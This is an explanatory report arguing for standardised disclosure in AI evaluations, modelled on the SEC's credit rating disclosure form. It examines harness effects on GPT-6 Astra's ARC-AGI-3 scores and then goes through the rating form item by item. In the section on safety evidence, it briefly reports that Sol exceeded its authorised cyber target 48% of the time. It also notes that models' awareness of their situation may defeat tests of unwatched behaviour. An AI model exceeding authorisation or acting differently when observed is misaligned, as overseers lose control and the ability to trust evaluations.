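# Standardised disclosure of methods and information quality in AI evaluations

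## Why an evaluation result needs a disclosure

An AI evaluation tests an AI model or system and produces a published result about its capability or safety. Companies publish these results when they release a model, and outside testers publish their own. Most readers see the result as a single percentage. That percentage should come with a disclosure, which is a statement of who ran the test, how, on what data, and how far a reader can trust the information behind it. Evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* described a field with no standard for what their reports include.

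### One model, one benchmark, two scores

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The same day the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of reasoning, published the model's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based puzzle games. A model receives no instructions, so it has to explore each game, infer the goal and plan how to reach it (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). Humans can solve all of the games. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players.

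ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both are for the same model on the same games, but with different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that supplies tools, manages memory and collects answers during a test.

ARC Prize's "Standard" harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The only reasoning a model keeps from one request to the next is what it writes down in notes. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests. When a conversation grows too long, it also condenses the earlier part, which OpenAI calls compaction.

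Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had explained why this matters so much in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which concerns Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, and Sol could no longer see its early moves. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

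ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
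| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The headline figures differ in effort as well as in harness, since 62.7% is the score at "max" and 99.9% the score at "high". This hardly affects the comparison, because the gap is still about 36 points with both harnesses at "max". In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run rather than an average of several, so a reader cannot tell from the table alone whether that reversal is a real effect or chance, or whether the 1.3-point difference between "high" and "max" with the adapter is.

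Readers can't make much of either headline number until they know which harness produced it. The Standard run compares different companies' models under equal conditions. The adapter run measures what Astra can do with the features its maker built for it, which is closer to what a paying customer would get. Without knowing this, a reader could take 62.7% for the model's ceiling and badly underestimate it, or take 99.9% for a like-for-like score and overestimate its lead over other models.

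The second mistake did happen. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote says that OpenAI ran Astra with its own harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance", but it does not name the settings or give Astra's 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how news outlets, including TNW itself, then repeated the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Comparing the mismatched figures gives a rise of nearly thirteenfold, but the proper comparison, 62.7% with 7.8%, still gives an eightfold one.

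ARC Prize used a plain harness because a harness built for a particular task can do the model's work for it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a test with Duke University in which a hand-crafted harness took Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on a game its builders knew and left it at 0% on an unfamiliar one. OpenAI's higher score was not a trick, because its two settings are general features open to any developer who uses its interface. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted the distinction in July, when OpenAI published its results for Sol. In remarks reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he granted that different settings for different providers could make comparisons unequal, but found this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". People can still disagree about which harness is right,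 but they need the disclosure to know which settings they are comparing.

*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the draft announcement OpenAI sent to journalists under embargo gave Astra's score as 98.6%. That is ARC Prize's figure for the adapter at "max" effort, so the later 99.9% may only reflect a switch to the figure for "high" effort. OpenAI states below its tables that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", but a reader would have to compare ARC Prize's table with OpenAI's to see that this could explain the change.

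### The vocabulary of testing

Some evaluations measure what a model can do, some look for bad behaviour such as lying or exceeding instructions, and others examine a company's safety procedures. Many use a benchmark, such as ARC-AGI-3, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, so that many models can be compared. Security experts evaluated Astra without a benchmark by spending time with it to see whether it could break into a well-defended browser, and that result is harder to put into a table.

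The harness can change what a benchmark measures, as the Astra case shows, and the effect is not limited to memory. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. Astra built maze solvers, patrol trackers and small software libraries for particular games. ARC Prize advises reading those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had no such help.

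Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. Extra attempts alone can raise a score considerably. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four. How much elicitation is appropriate depends on the purpose. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack should make a strong effort, because a weak one can make a dangerous model look harmless. In a comparison between models, equal effort on each may matter more than maximum effort. In both cases, readers need to know how much effort the evaluator made.

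Developers, the companies that build the models, usually publish their results with the model in a model report, also called a model card or system card. These documents can be long without being informative. Google issued a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. The blogger thezvi went through both and complained in *Gemini 4 Argon* that he often found scores whose meaning he had no way to determine. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers quoted by TNW, complained that OpenAI's report on Astra did not even give the number of items in an internal test of hallucination (confident false statements).

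That omission matters when a reported result changes. Forlini found that the hallucination rate in OpenAI's announcement went from 4.2% to 2% within hours and was back at 4.2% the next day. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. That may be the reason, but a reader cannot judge whether it fits without knowing the size of the test. If each item counts once, a change of 2.2 points is about one answer in a test of 50 items and 110 answers in a test of 5,000.

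### Who runs evaluations and who relies on them

Developers test their own models before and after release. Third-party evaluators, meaning anyone other than the developer, include academics, government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and nonprofits such as ARC Prize, METR (which studies how far models can act on their own) and SecureBio (which tests knowledge of biology). The work of these groups overlaps in published results. ARC Prize ran the 99.9% test, but with memory features that OpenAI designed. OpenAI's launch tables mix scores from its own staff with scores from outside benchmark makers, and some of the figures for Anthropic's models reflect changes to the test that only Anthropic's report describes. A single line at the top of such a table saying who did the testing would be false for some of the scores.

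Developers are the first to use evaluation results. They test a model, fix problems and test it again before deciding whether to release it, as Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR. After OpenAI concluded that Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own risk framework, it released a version that refuses the more advanced requests, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack. Business customers use scores to choose between models. Developers also use outside benchmarks to compare their models with others. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the ARC Prize foundation's technical report for that year, states that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all gave ARC-AGI scores in their model cards in 2025. Policymakers are also among the readers for whom ARC Prize publishes its methods.

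Almost no one outside the developer and the evaluator can repeat the test, so other people have to rely on what those two publish about it. ARC Prize keeps the games it uses for official scores off the public internet, because a model that had seen them would no longer be learning an unfamiliar game. A single Astra run cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. Some of the results that matter most for safety come from versions of a model without its production safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot obtain.

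### Good test, full report, safe model

Readers often treat three separate questions as one: whether the test was good, whether the evaluator reported it fully, and whether the model is safe. The answer to any one of these can be yes while the answers to the others are no.

A good test measures what it claims to measure, and OpenAI's cyber results show how doubt about this can arise. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. OpenAI acknowledged that the models might have seen those flaws in training, and built a second version from flaws of the previous three months, on which it reported scores of 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol. The drop does not prove that the models had remembered answers, because the newer flaws may be harder. But it does make Astra's perfect score on the older set weak evidence of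 how it would do against software flaws it has never seen. More detail about the harness and settings would not have fixed this. It is also hard to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of the test, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, told NPR.

An evaluation can be weak even if it is fully reported. SecureBio tested Astra before release and published its working conditions under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. OpenAI had agreed to five business days, but according to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its work and ultimately got four days. Publishing these conditions gave readers a reason to put less weight on any finding that Astra could not do something, since four days may be too few to find out whether it can.

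Full reporting also has to cover the particular result, because practice can differ from a general policy. ARC Prize's policy is more open than most and covers funding, conflicts of interest, data security and both harnesses. It also caps spending at $10,000 for any single run on the semi-private games, but all twelve Astra runs in the table above cost more than that. There may be a simple explanation, such as an outdated cap. Still, someone who relied on the policy would wrongly conclude that each of the September runs cost $10,000 or less.

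A test can provide only part of the evidence for judging whether a model is safe, and ARC-AGI-3 was never meant to provide any. Other tests do provide some. OpenAI reports that on one cyber task, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while Astra never did. Even if that test was sound and fully reported, it would not show what Astra does when it believes nobody is watching. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test this. Disclosure is not evidence of safety either. OpenAI disclosed that Astra had crossed the "Critical" threshold, but its openness is no reason to think the model less capable of harm.

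A disclosure remedies incomplete reporting. It helps readers judge whether a test was good by revealing faults such as too little time, leaked test items or unequal harnesses. It cannot certify that a model is safe, and a reviewer would be wrong to treat a completed form as a pass.

### The comparison with credit ratings

Finance has had a similar problem for much longer. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower or security is to default, expressed as a symbol such as AAA or BB+. Investors rely on these ratings, but most cannot check them because they lack the agency's analysts and access to the borrower. The party that wants the rating usually pays for it, which gives the agency an incentive to rate favourably. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission now requires registered agencies to publish a standard form with each rating action, covering the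 method, the data and their limits.

Like a credit rating, an AI evaluation score condenses findings for an audience that cannot repeat the work, and the tested party has influence over the tester. This influence is in some ways a bigger problem in AI. Developers often grade their own models, which no bond investor would accept from a borrower, and third-party evaluators who take no fee still depend on developers for access. Credit ratings therefore offer a useful precedent, because they have a mandatory disclosure form, which AI evaluation lacks, and anyone can examine the record of its use.

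The comparison with credit ratings is limited, because a rating is a forecast that anyone can check once the borrower pays or defaults. With a benchmark score, the developer replaces the model, often within months, and no later event shows whether 62.7% or 99.9% described it better. An investor who distrusts an agency's form can look up past defaults among the borrowers it rated, while the reader of an evaluation has mainly the facts that the evaluator recorded at the time.

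## The credit rating form, item by item

The form that registered US agencies publish with their ratings has up to 15 numbered items. The items cover the method, the data, the agency's conflicts of interest and how easily the rating could change. Agencies register as "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose Rule 17g-7 sets the requirements for the form.

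### From the mortgage crisis to Rule 17g-7

A mortgage-backed security pays investors out of the instalments on a pool of home loans. In the years before 2008, the agencies gave top ratings to many such securities, which lost much of their value when US borrowers stopped paying. The SEC proposed a first series of changes to its rules in June 2008. It later said it was responding to concerns about the integrity of the agencies' process for rating structured finance products, which are securities built from pools of loans or other debts. One proposal would have made agencies either publish a report with each structured finance rating or use separate symbols for such ratings, but the SEC deferred it in November 2009.

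Congress then put the requirement into the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, the main US financial reform law after the crisis. The Act listed most of what the form should contain. The SEC proposed a rule in May 2011 and adopted it in 2014, keeping close to the Act's wording. Agencies have had to comply since 15 June 2015. The SEC's *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2014), the release that explains the final rule, quotes a letter from two advocacy groups, the Consumer Federation of America and Americans for Financial Reform. The groups argued that ratings had been a "black box", and that agencies could "play fast and loose with their own rating methodologies" because users knew so little about the assumptions and data.

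### When a form is due and how it must look

An agency must publish the form whenever it takes a "rating action". The current rule, *Disclosure requirements* in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations), defines this as publishing a preliminary or initial rating, upgrading or downgrading a rating, or affirming or withdrawing one after a review. The SEC originally proposed more triggers. After agencies objected, it dropped announcements that a rating is under review, as well as affirmations and withdrawals that involve no credit analysis, such as a withdrawal because the borrower has repaid the debt. Moody's, one of the largest agencies, had argued that a broad definition would encourage agencies to comment on their ratings less often.

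An agency must release the form with the rating, to the same people. An agency that publishes its ratings for free must also publish its forms for free, but one that sells subscriptions need only give the forms to subscribers. The SEC considered making agencies publish the form for a new security at least five business days before the first sale. It dropped the idea after agencies replied that they often receive their information too late to do this. The rule exempts ratings of foreign issuers whose securities are sold only outside the United States.

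The items appear in a fixed order, each with a title and a reference to the paragraph of the rule that requires it. An agency otherwise designs its own form, which must be "easy to use and helpful". Items 11 to 13, on how much a rating could change and why, must also be directly comparable across types of borrower and security. S&P, another of the largest agencies, took this to mean comparability between agencies and called it difficult, if not impossible. The SEC replied that it meant comparability within one agency's ratings, so that a reader can compare the agency's entry for a company bond with its entry for a mortgage security.

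Agencies also disagreed with the SEC about how much of the form they could write in advance. The SEC estimated that the forms would cost the industry about $15.6 million to set up and $196.8 million a year to produce. It expected agencies to write standard passages, reuse them across similar ratings and adapt them where necessary. Morningstar, a smaller agency, considered the estimate too low because each rating would need its own analysis. Several agencies, including Morningstar, also predicted that the form would produce boilerplate. The SEC answered that disclosures should be as specific to each rating as possible and that "lengthy boilerplate disclaimers" would not be acceptable. It did not expect agencies to reveal confidential or proprietary information.

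### A completed form

On 4 September 2026 the Japan Credit Rating Agency (JCR), which is registered with the SEC, gave an AA- rating to a new five-year, 10 billion yen bond from Toyoda Gosei, a Japanese maker of car parts (Kamimura and Ono, 2026). The press release is one page long, and the disclosure form that comes with it is five. JCR may not have needed to publish the form, since the exemption for foreign issuers would apply if the bond is sold only outside the United States.

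| Item | Paragraph of the rule | Subject | JCR's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | The rating and what it applies to | Refers to the press release |
| 2 | B | Version of the methodology | Refers to the press release |
| 3 | C | Main assumptions and principles | Five general factors |
| 4 | D | Limitations and excluded risks | Covers only the likelihood of payment |
| 5 | E | Reliability of the data and limits on access | General warning about possible errors |
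| 6 | F | Outside due diligence | None |
| 7 | G | Payment reports used for monitoring | None |
| 8 | H | Types of data | Audited accounts, explanations of the business, bond documents |
| 9 | I | Overall quality of information compared with similar ratings | No particular weakness |
| 10 | J | Conflicts of interest | Paid by the issuer's side, no other paid services |
| 11 | K | Potential volatility | Seven causes of change, mostly by one notch |
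| 12 | L | Past performance and expected default | Link to default statistics, no estimate |
| 13 | M | The five assumptions that matter most | Five areas, each most likely worth one notch |
| 14 | N | Promises to investors in asset-backed securities | Not applicable |
| 15 | (a)(2) | Due diligence certifications | None (the form ends at item 14) |

A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as the step from AA- to A+.

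### The method: items 2 to 4

Item 2 (B) identifies the version of the methodology. The SEC gave the example "RMBS Rating Methodology 3.0, implemented February 12, 2011", followed by a web address (RMBS are residential mortgage-backed securities). S&P saw little benefit in the item, because investors could already find its methods on its website. But agencies revise their models, so two similar securities may have ratings from different versions, and a reader who knows the versions can see that the ratings may not be comparable. JCR's press release names a general methodology dated October 2024 and one for car parts makers dated August 2023, which is enough to find the right documents.

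Item 3 (C) covers the main assumptions and principles behind the methodology. For structured finance, it must include assumptions about the correlation of defaults, meaning how far borrowers tend to default together. Suppose that each of 1,000 loans has a 5% chance of default. If the borrowers default independently, the number of defaults will almost always fall between about 30 and 70, and investors with the first claim on the payments face little risk. If a fall in house prices can push many borrowers into default at once, the average is still 50, but there is a real chance of several hundred defaults. A rating that assumes independence can be badly wrong when defaults are correlated, even if the estimate for each loan is right.

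For a company bond, JCR lists five factors: the business, its finances and assets, its access to cash, support from related parties such as a parent company, and the bond's place in the order of payment. The entry doesn't mention Toyoda Gosei or the car industry but includes a remark about losses at financial institutions, which suggests that JCR wrote it for issuers of every kind.

Item 4 (D) covers the limitations of the rating. The agency has to list the risks that the rating excludes and explain the limits of its opinion on the risk it did assess. A bond with a high rating can still fall in price or be hard to sell, and an investor might wrongly assume that the rating covers those risks. JCR names price changes and market liquidity as excluded risks, and adds that its rating is a summary opinion, not an estimate of the probability of default.

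### The information behind the rating: items 5, 8 and 9

Item 5 (E) concerns the uncertainty of the rating. The agency must give information on the reliability, accuracy and quality of its data, and state how far the essential data were reliable or limited. Under the eCFR text, this statement must include any gaps in historical data and any lack of access to documents or other information that would have led to a better-informed rating. The two advocacy groups wanted the rule to single out complex securities and those without a track record. The SEC agreed with the aim but thought the wording already covered such securities.

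Kamimura and Ono's form states under item 5 that JCR obtained its information from the issuer and other sources it trusts, that this information may contain errors "due to human, non-human or other causes", and that JCR gives no warranty for it. The entry closely resembles the legal disclaimer at the foot of the press release. It does not say whether the historical data had gaps or whether there were documents JCR could not see. A reader therefore learns that errors are possible, as in any rating, but not whether this one had a particular weakness.

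Item 8 (H) describes the types of data the agency relied on. The SEC originally proposed a description of "the data", but agencies objected that this could overload investors and expose confidential material, so the final rule requires only the types. JCR's entry is short but more useful than its item 5. It lists audited financial statements, explanations of business performance and management plans, and the documents for the bond, all supplied by the "rating stakeholders". This shows investors that JCR relied mainly on information from parties with an interest in the rating, although an outside auditor had checked the accounts.

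Item 9 (I) requires an overall assessment of the quality of the information, compared with what the agency has when it rates similar borrowers or securities. The comparison gives readers a standard, which item 5 may not, and "reliable" means little without one. S&P asked the SEC to replace this requirement with a simpler statement of whether essential data were available, whether the agency believed them reliable, and whether its access to data was more limited than usual. The SEC kept its own wording, partly because S&P's version did not explicitly require an overall comparison.

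JCR reports "no particular weakness" in the information compared with that for comparable issuers, and says the information met its policies, which can be met by an audit, a warranty from the issuer, publication by the issuer or independent media, or scrutiny by a JCR analyst. This answers the question in the rule, but JCR does not name the comparable issuers. It also does not say which safeguards applied to which information, which matters because an independent audit is much stronger support than the issuer's own warranty.

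A favourable comparison can also hide a problem that affects a whole class of securities. If nobody has any default history for a new kind of security, the information behind each rating may be no worse than usual for that kind and still be very poor. This problem belongs under item 5, so a reader needs good entries under both items.

### Payment and the signed statement: item 10 and the attestation

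Under item 10 (J), the agency must state whether it was paid for the rating and, if so, whether by the issuer's side (the borrower or a firm that arranged the sale) or by someone else. It must also say whether the same payer bought other services from it in the last financial year. Moody's opposed the second disclosure because agencies try to shield their analysts from such information. The SEC kept it but refused a request to include the amount of revenue, which would have exposed analysts to more of this information. In its entry, JCR states that it was paid by one of "issuer, underwriter, depositor or sponsor", without specifying which, and that it sold the payer no services other than ratings.

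Item 10 also applies when an agency discovers that a conflict of interest influenced an earlier rating. The form for the resulting revision or affirmation must describe the conflict and its effect, and list the affected ratings with their dates. If the agency leaves the rating unchanged, it must explain why.

The agency also attaches an attestation to the form. A person responsible for the rating signs a statement that, to the best of their knowledge, no other business activity influenced the rating, the rating depends solely on the merits of the borrower or security, and it is an independent evaluation of credit risk. Two agencies feared that this would make employees personally liable. S&P suggested naming the chair of the committee that decided the rating instead. The SEC insisted on a signature because someone who has to sign has a reason to check the facts first, and can refuse if the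 statement is untrue. All three statements concern the agency's independence, not the accuracy of the data or the completeness of the form, so a person could truthfully sign the attestation for a rating based on poor information.

### How far the rating could move: items 11 to 13

Item 11 (K) lists the factors that are reasonably likely to change the rating, and how much they could change it under market conditions the agency considers relevant. The proposed rule covered any factor that "might" lead to a change. The rating agency DBRS suggested the narrower wording, and the SEC accepted it to avoid long lists of remote possibilities. The SEC also generally agreed with the advocacy groups, who wanted agencies to name specific events, such as a 5% drop in house prices.

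Item 12 (L) covers the rating's past performance, the expected probability of default and the expected loss if default occurs. Most agencies only rank borrowers by relative risk, and the SEC did not want them to change what their ratings mean, so it accepts historical default statistics for the class of rating instead of numerical forecasts. JCR links to its historical statistics.

Item 13 (M) is the most demanding part of the form. The agency must identify the five assumptions that would most affect the rating if each alone proved false, and show each effect with specific examples. If fewer than five assumptions would affect the rating, it lists only those. Before the SEC adopted the rule, Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) predicted that this would be a "mechanical exercise" with results too vague to be useful. S&P pointed out that many assumptions depend on one another, which makes it hard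 to isolate their effects. The SEC answered that agencies should explain such links where they matter.

The five areas in Kamimura and Ono's form are the issuer's business, its finances and assets, its access to cash, its related parties, and the general economy. For each one, JCR states that the rating could change if its assumptions turn out to be inaccurate, most likely by one notch and possibly by a few. But the entries don't include the assumptions, such as an expected profit, debt level or growth rate, or mention any event specific to Toyoda Gosei. An informative entry might give the profit margin JCR expects and state that a margin two percentage points lower for two years would reduce the rating to A+. An investor who disagreed with the forecast could then work out how their own forecast would affect the rating.

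JCR's wording is at least comparable with its wording for other borrowers, as the rule requires of items 11 to 13. But an agency can easily meet that requirement by using the same general text every time, and then readers learn nothing from the comparison. Comparing entries is useful only if they contain figures or examples that differ from one rating to the next.

### Securities backed by loans: items 6, 7, 14 and 15

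An asset-backed security pays investors from a pool of loans or similar assets, so its rating depends on information about thousands of borrowers. Sellers often hire an outside firm to check that information, a service called due diligence. According to the law firm Chapman, the SEC's definition of due diligence includes reviewing the assets to check whether the seller's or lender's data about them are accurate.

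The outside firm must describe what it reviewed and summarise its findings on a separate certificate, Form ABS Due Diligence-15E. The rating agency publishes any certificate it receives as item 15, even if it did not use the review. In item 6 (F), the agency either summarises the findings or refers to the certificate, and states whether and how far it used the review. Readers need to know this because a thorough review of the loans is no evidence of a rating's quality if the agency ignored it.

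Before these requirements, investors typically got a few paragraphs on due diligence in a rating report, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Due Diligence Providers for MBS and ABS Prepare for Increased Transparency, Liability* (2015). In July 2015, a JPMorgan deal became the first security backed by jumbo mortgages (loans too large for the government-backed mortgage companies to buy) to come under the new rules. The published documents included detailed reports by three due diligence firms on individual loans, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *First Jumbo MBS Subject to SEC’s Due Diligence Disclosure Requirements* (2015).

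A detailed certificate can still mislead if the firm checked an unrepresentative selection of loans. KBRA has warned that issuers were moving from reviewing every loan to reviewing a sample, and that removing loans from the sampling process could skew the results. For example, if a seller takes out the doubtful loans before the firm draws its sample, the error rate in the sample will be lower than in the original pool. Readers therefore also need to know how the firm chose the loans.

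Item 7 (G) concerns monitoring after the first rating. The servicer, which collects the loan payments, regularly reports on payments and arrears, and the agency must disclose how and how often it used these reports. Item 14 (N) describes the seller's promises about the loans, such as that they met certain lending standards, and the investors' remedies if a promise proves false. The agency must explain how these differ from the terms of similar securities. DBRS complained that an earlier version of this requirement was very expensive and of little value to investors. The SEC then limited item 14 to promises about the loan pool that appear in the sale documents, and required it only for preliminary ratings, initial ratings and the first rating action after a material change in those promises.

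Ratings of these securities can come with lengthy disclosures. Morningstar DBRS's *US ABS/RMBS* (2022), which accompanied an announcement about 42 mortgage securities, was Part 5 of the disclosure report.

### The rating history file

The form describes a rating on the day it appears. Paragraph (b) of the rule requires a separate file that lets readers check how an agency's ratings turned out. The file lists every initial rating, upgrade, downgrade and withdrawal in the classes of rating for which the agency is registered. The agency must offer it free on its website and update it at least monthly. For agencies already registered when the rule took effect in June 2015, the file goes back to ratings in force three years earlier. It uses XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), a format in which software can read each name, date and rating as a separate field.

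According to the eCFR text, an agency has 12 months to add a rating action to the file if the issuer's side paid for the rating, and 24 months otherwise. The SEC recognised that some agencies, especially those that rely on subscriptions, earn money by selling access to old ratings, and that the delays would protect part of this income. The file is therefore useful for judging an agency's record but not for following current ratings.

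When an agency withdraws a rating, it must classify the reason as a default, full repayment or something else. Otherwise, an agency could make its record look better than it is by withdrawing the ratings of struggling borrowers. The agency may remove the rating's history from the file 15 years after it disclosed the withdrawal. The file leaves out announcements that a rating is under review, even though the SEC cited research showing that share and bond prices react to them.

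### The European rule

The European Union asks about information quality more directly. Annex I of Regulation 1060/2009 requires an agency to state prominently with any rating "whether it considers satisfactory the quality of information available on the rated entity". The agency must also state how far it has verified the information it received.

This differs from item 9 of the US form, where an agency only has to say how the information compares with that behind similar ratings. An agency in the EU has to judge the information by an absolute standard, so it can't excuse poor data by pointing out that the data on other borrowers are equally poor. The statement about verification also has no direct equivalent in the US form. Items 6 and 15 only cover checks by outside firms, and only for asset-backed securities. In item 9, JCR mentions scrutiny by its own analysts as one possible safeguard,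 but it did not have to disclose whether they checked anything in this case.

Unlike the US form, the EU rule is backed by a list of infringements in the consolidated regulation (EUR-Lex, 2024). It is an infringement to issue a rating, or fail to withdraw one, when the quality of the information is unsatisfactory or raises serious questions about whether the agency can provide a credible rating. The same applies when reliable data are lacking or a new type of security is too complex. The statement of satisfaction is therefore less informative than it first appears, because an agency that answered "no" would be admitting that it should not have published the rating. The account of verification can vary much more between ratings, so it is likely to be more informative.

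When an agency rates a government, the EU requires it to publish a detailed research report with the rating. The report must be clear and easy to understand, and must explain all the assumptions, parameters, limits and uncertainties the agency took into account.

These duties don't apply to private ratings, which the regulation excludes. An agency prepares a private rating for one client, who may share it in confidence with no more than 150 people. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises rating agencies in the EU, is also concerned about ratings that agencies sell only to selected subscribers. Unlike private ratings, these can serve regulatory purposes. In its *Call for Evidence On the restricted subscription and private credit ratings* (2026), ESMA observed that investors increasingly use both kinds alongside or instead of public ratings. It asked market participants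 what information subscribers receive with their ratings, and how this compares with what accompanies a public rating.

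## What the credit rating form achieved and where it failed

US credit rating agencies have published the form since June 2015. The main studies of the post-crisis reforms examine the Dodd-Frank Act as a whole or use other disclosures, so they do not test whether the form helps investors. The best evidence on the form is indirect and comes from inspections, enforcement cases and the SEC's analysis.

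The form did change where investors can find information, by attaching to each rating the version of the method and the types of data the agency used. Agencies already had to describe their general methods when they registered, and some added risk factors or links to their press releases. But as the SEC pointed out in 2014, someone interested in a particular rating might not know which version of a method or what types of data were behind it.

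### Ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act

The law professor Frank Partnoy judged the reforms a failure. His *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (2017) cites a 2015 study by Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang, who found that ratings became less useful after the Act. Agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, meaning poor ratings for borrowers who did not default. Investors also learned less from downgrades than before.

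Dimitrov, Palia and Tang suggested that the cost of regulation was to blame. An agency that fears penalties for generous ratings might protect itself by rating everyone lower, so a downgrade may reflect the agency's caution rather than news about the borrower. Partnoy doubts this explanation and warns that the cause is hard to isolate. Either way, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang's study isn't evidence against the form, because it appeared in the year the form became compulsory and used older data.

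Partnoy's own explanation is that ratings work as "regulatory licences". Investors and borrowers need them to satisfy rules, whether or not they contain useful information. Congress told federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their regulations, but many remained in those regulations and in other laws. Federal law on highway finance, for example, still made some credit depend on an investment-grade rating from two agencies. Private policies also changed little. In late 2015 CalPERS, California's public pension fund, adopted portfolio limits based on ratings from Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

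Partnoy also points to the agencies' profits. Moody's shares rose about 355% between the signing of the Act and January 2017, while the S&P 500 rose about 112%. This shows that the reforms did not hurt the business, but a profitable agency could still produce informative ratings. The agencies reply that borrowers with lower ratings do default more often. Partnoy answers that anyone could predict defaults as well by following market prices and the news.

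His article covers reliance on ratings, oversight, legal liability and rating methods, so it assesses the reform as a whole, not the form specifically. But if he is right about regulatory licences, they would limit what any form can do. A fund manager whose policy requires an A rating needs that rating but has little reason to read five pages about how the agency arrived at it.

Researchers have made little use of the other data that agencies must publish, partly for a technical reason, since a program written to extract the rating histories missed some of the data. Baghai and Becker (2020) used rating histories to study commercial mortgage ratings, and Qin and Zhou (2023) used them to study whether ratings paid for by investors are better. Livingston, Nicolosi and Zhou (2021) used the performance statistics in agencies' registration filings. None of these studies tested the form.

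### What inspectors found

The Dodd-Frank Act also created the Office of Credit Ratings within the SEC. The office must examine every registered agency at least once a year and publish a summary of its findings. Partnoy goes through the summary from December 2015, which describes several failures that a reader of the published ratings could not have seen:

- Analysts at one of the larger agencies made inaccurate disclosures about its methods. The agency also failed to correct an error in calculations behind some ratings, or to disclose what the error meant for them.
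- Another larger agency assigned several ratings that differed from the results of its own model, without properly documenting why.
- At one larger agency, internal rating records directly contradicted what it had published.
- At two larger agencies, rating files contained inaccurate information or lacked required documents, including the inputs to models for structured finance ratings.

Partnoy does not say whether any of these errors appeared in the new forms, which had been compulsory for only six months when the summary came out. The findings are still relevant to the form because they show how inspectors can test a disclosure. The inspectors could check the published statements against the agencies' internal records, except where the model inputs were missing.

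The office does not normally name the agencies at fault. Partnoy requested the names under the Freedom of Information Act, and the SEC refused. An investor who reads that a "larger" agency misdescribed its methods therefore cannot tell whose forms to distrust, and the careless agency's reputation suffers no more than its rivals'. According to Partnoy, the SEC did not discipline any agency or official for these violations. In *Credit Rating Agencies*, a student law review article, Bradshaw (2021) examined later summaries and concluded that the office neither deters misconduct nor enforces the rules. Bradshaw proposes making it easier to sue the agencies.

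### The S&P and DBRS cases

The SEC sometimes acts on a false description of a method. Its case against S&P concerned conduit/fusion bonds, which are backed by pools of commercial mortgages. Each pool holds at least 20 loans to unrelated borrowers in different places, according to *Standard & Poor's Ratings Services*, an entry in NYU's database of enforcement actions.

The dispute was over the debt service coverage ratio, which is a property's annual net operating income divided by the loan payments due that year. A building that earns $1.2 million and owes $1 million has a ratio of 1.2. If an agency assumes payments of only $900,000, the ratio rises to 1.33 and the loan looks safer, although nothing about the building has changed.

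Mondaq's *S&P Receives a One-Year Suspension for MBS Ratings Misconduct* reports that S&P issued new criteria for these ratings in 2009. In late 2010 it changed how it calculated the ratio without disclosing the change. The new calculation reduced the credit enhancement that a security needed for a given rating, according to National Mortgage News' *S&P Agrees to One-Year Ban from Rating Conduit CMBS*. Credit enhancement absorbs losses before they reach the holders of the rated bond, so investors had less protection than the same rating would have required before.

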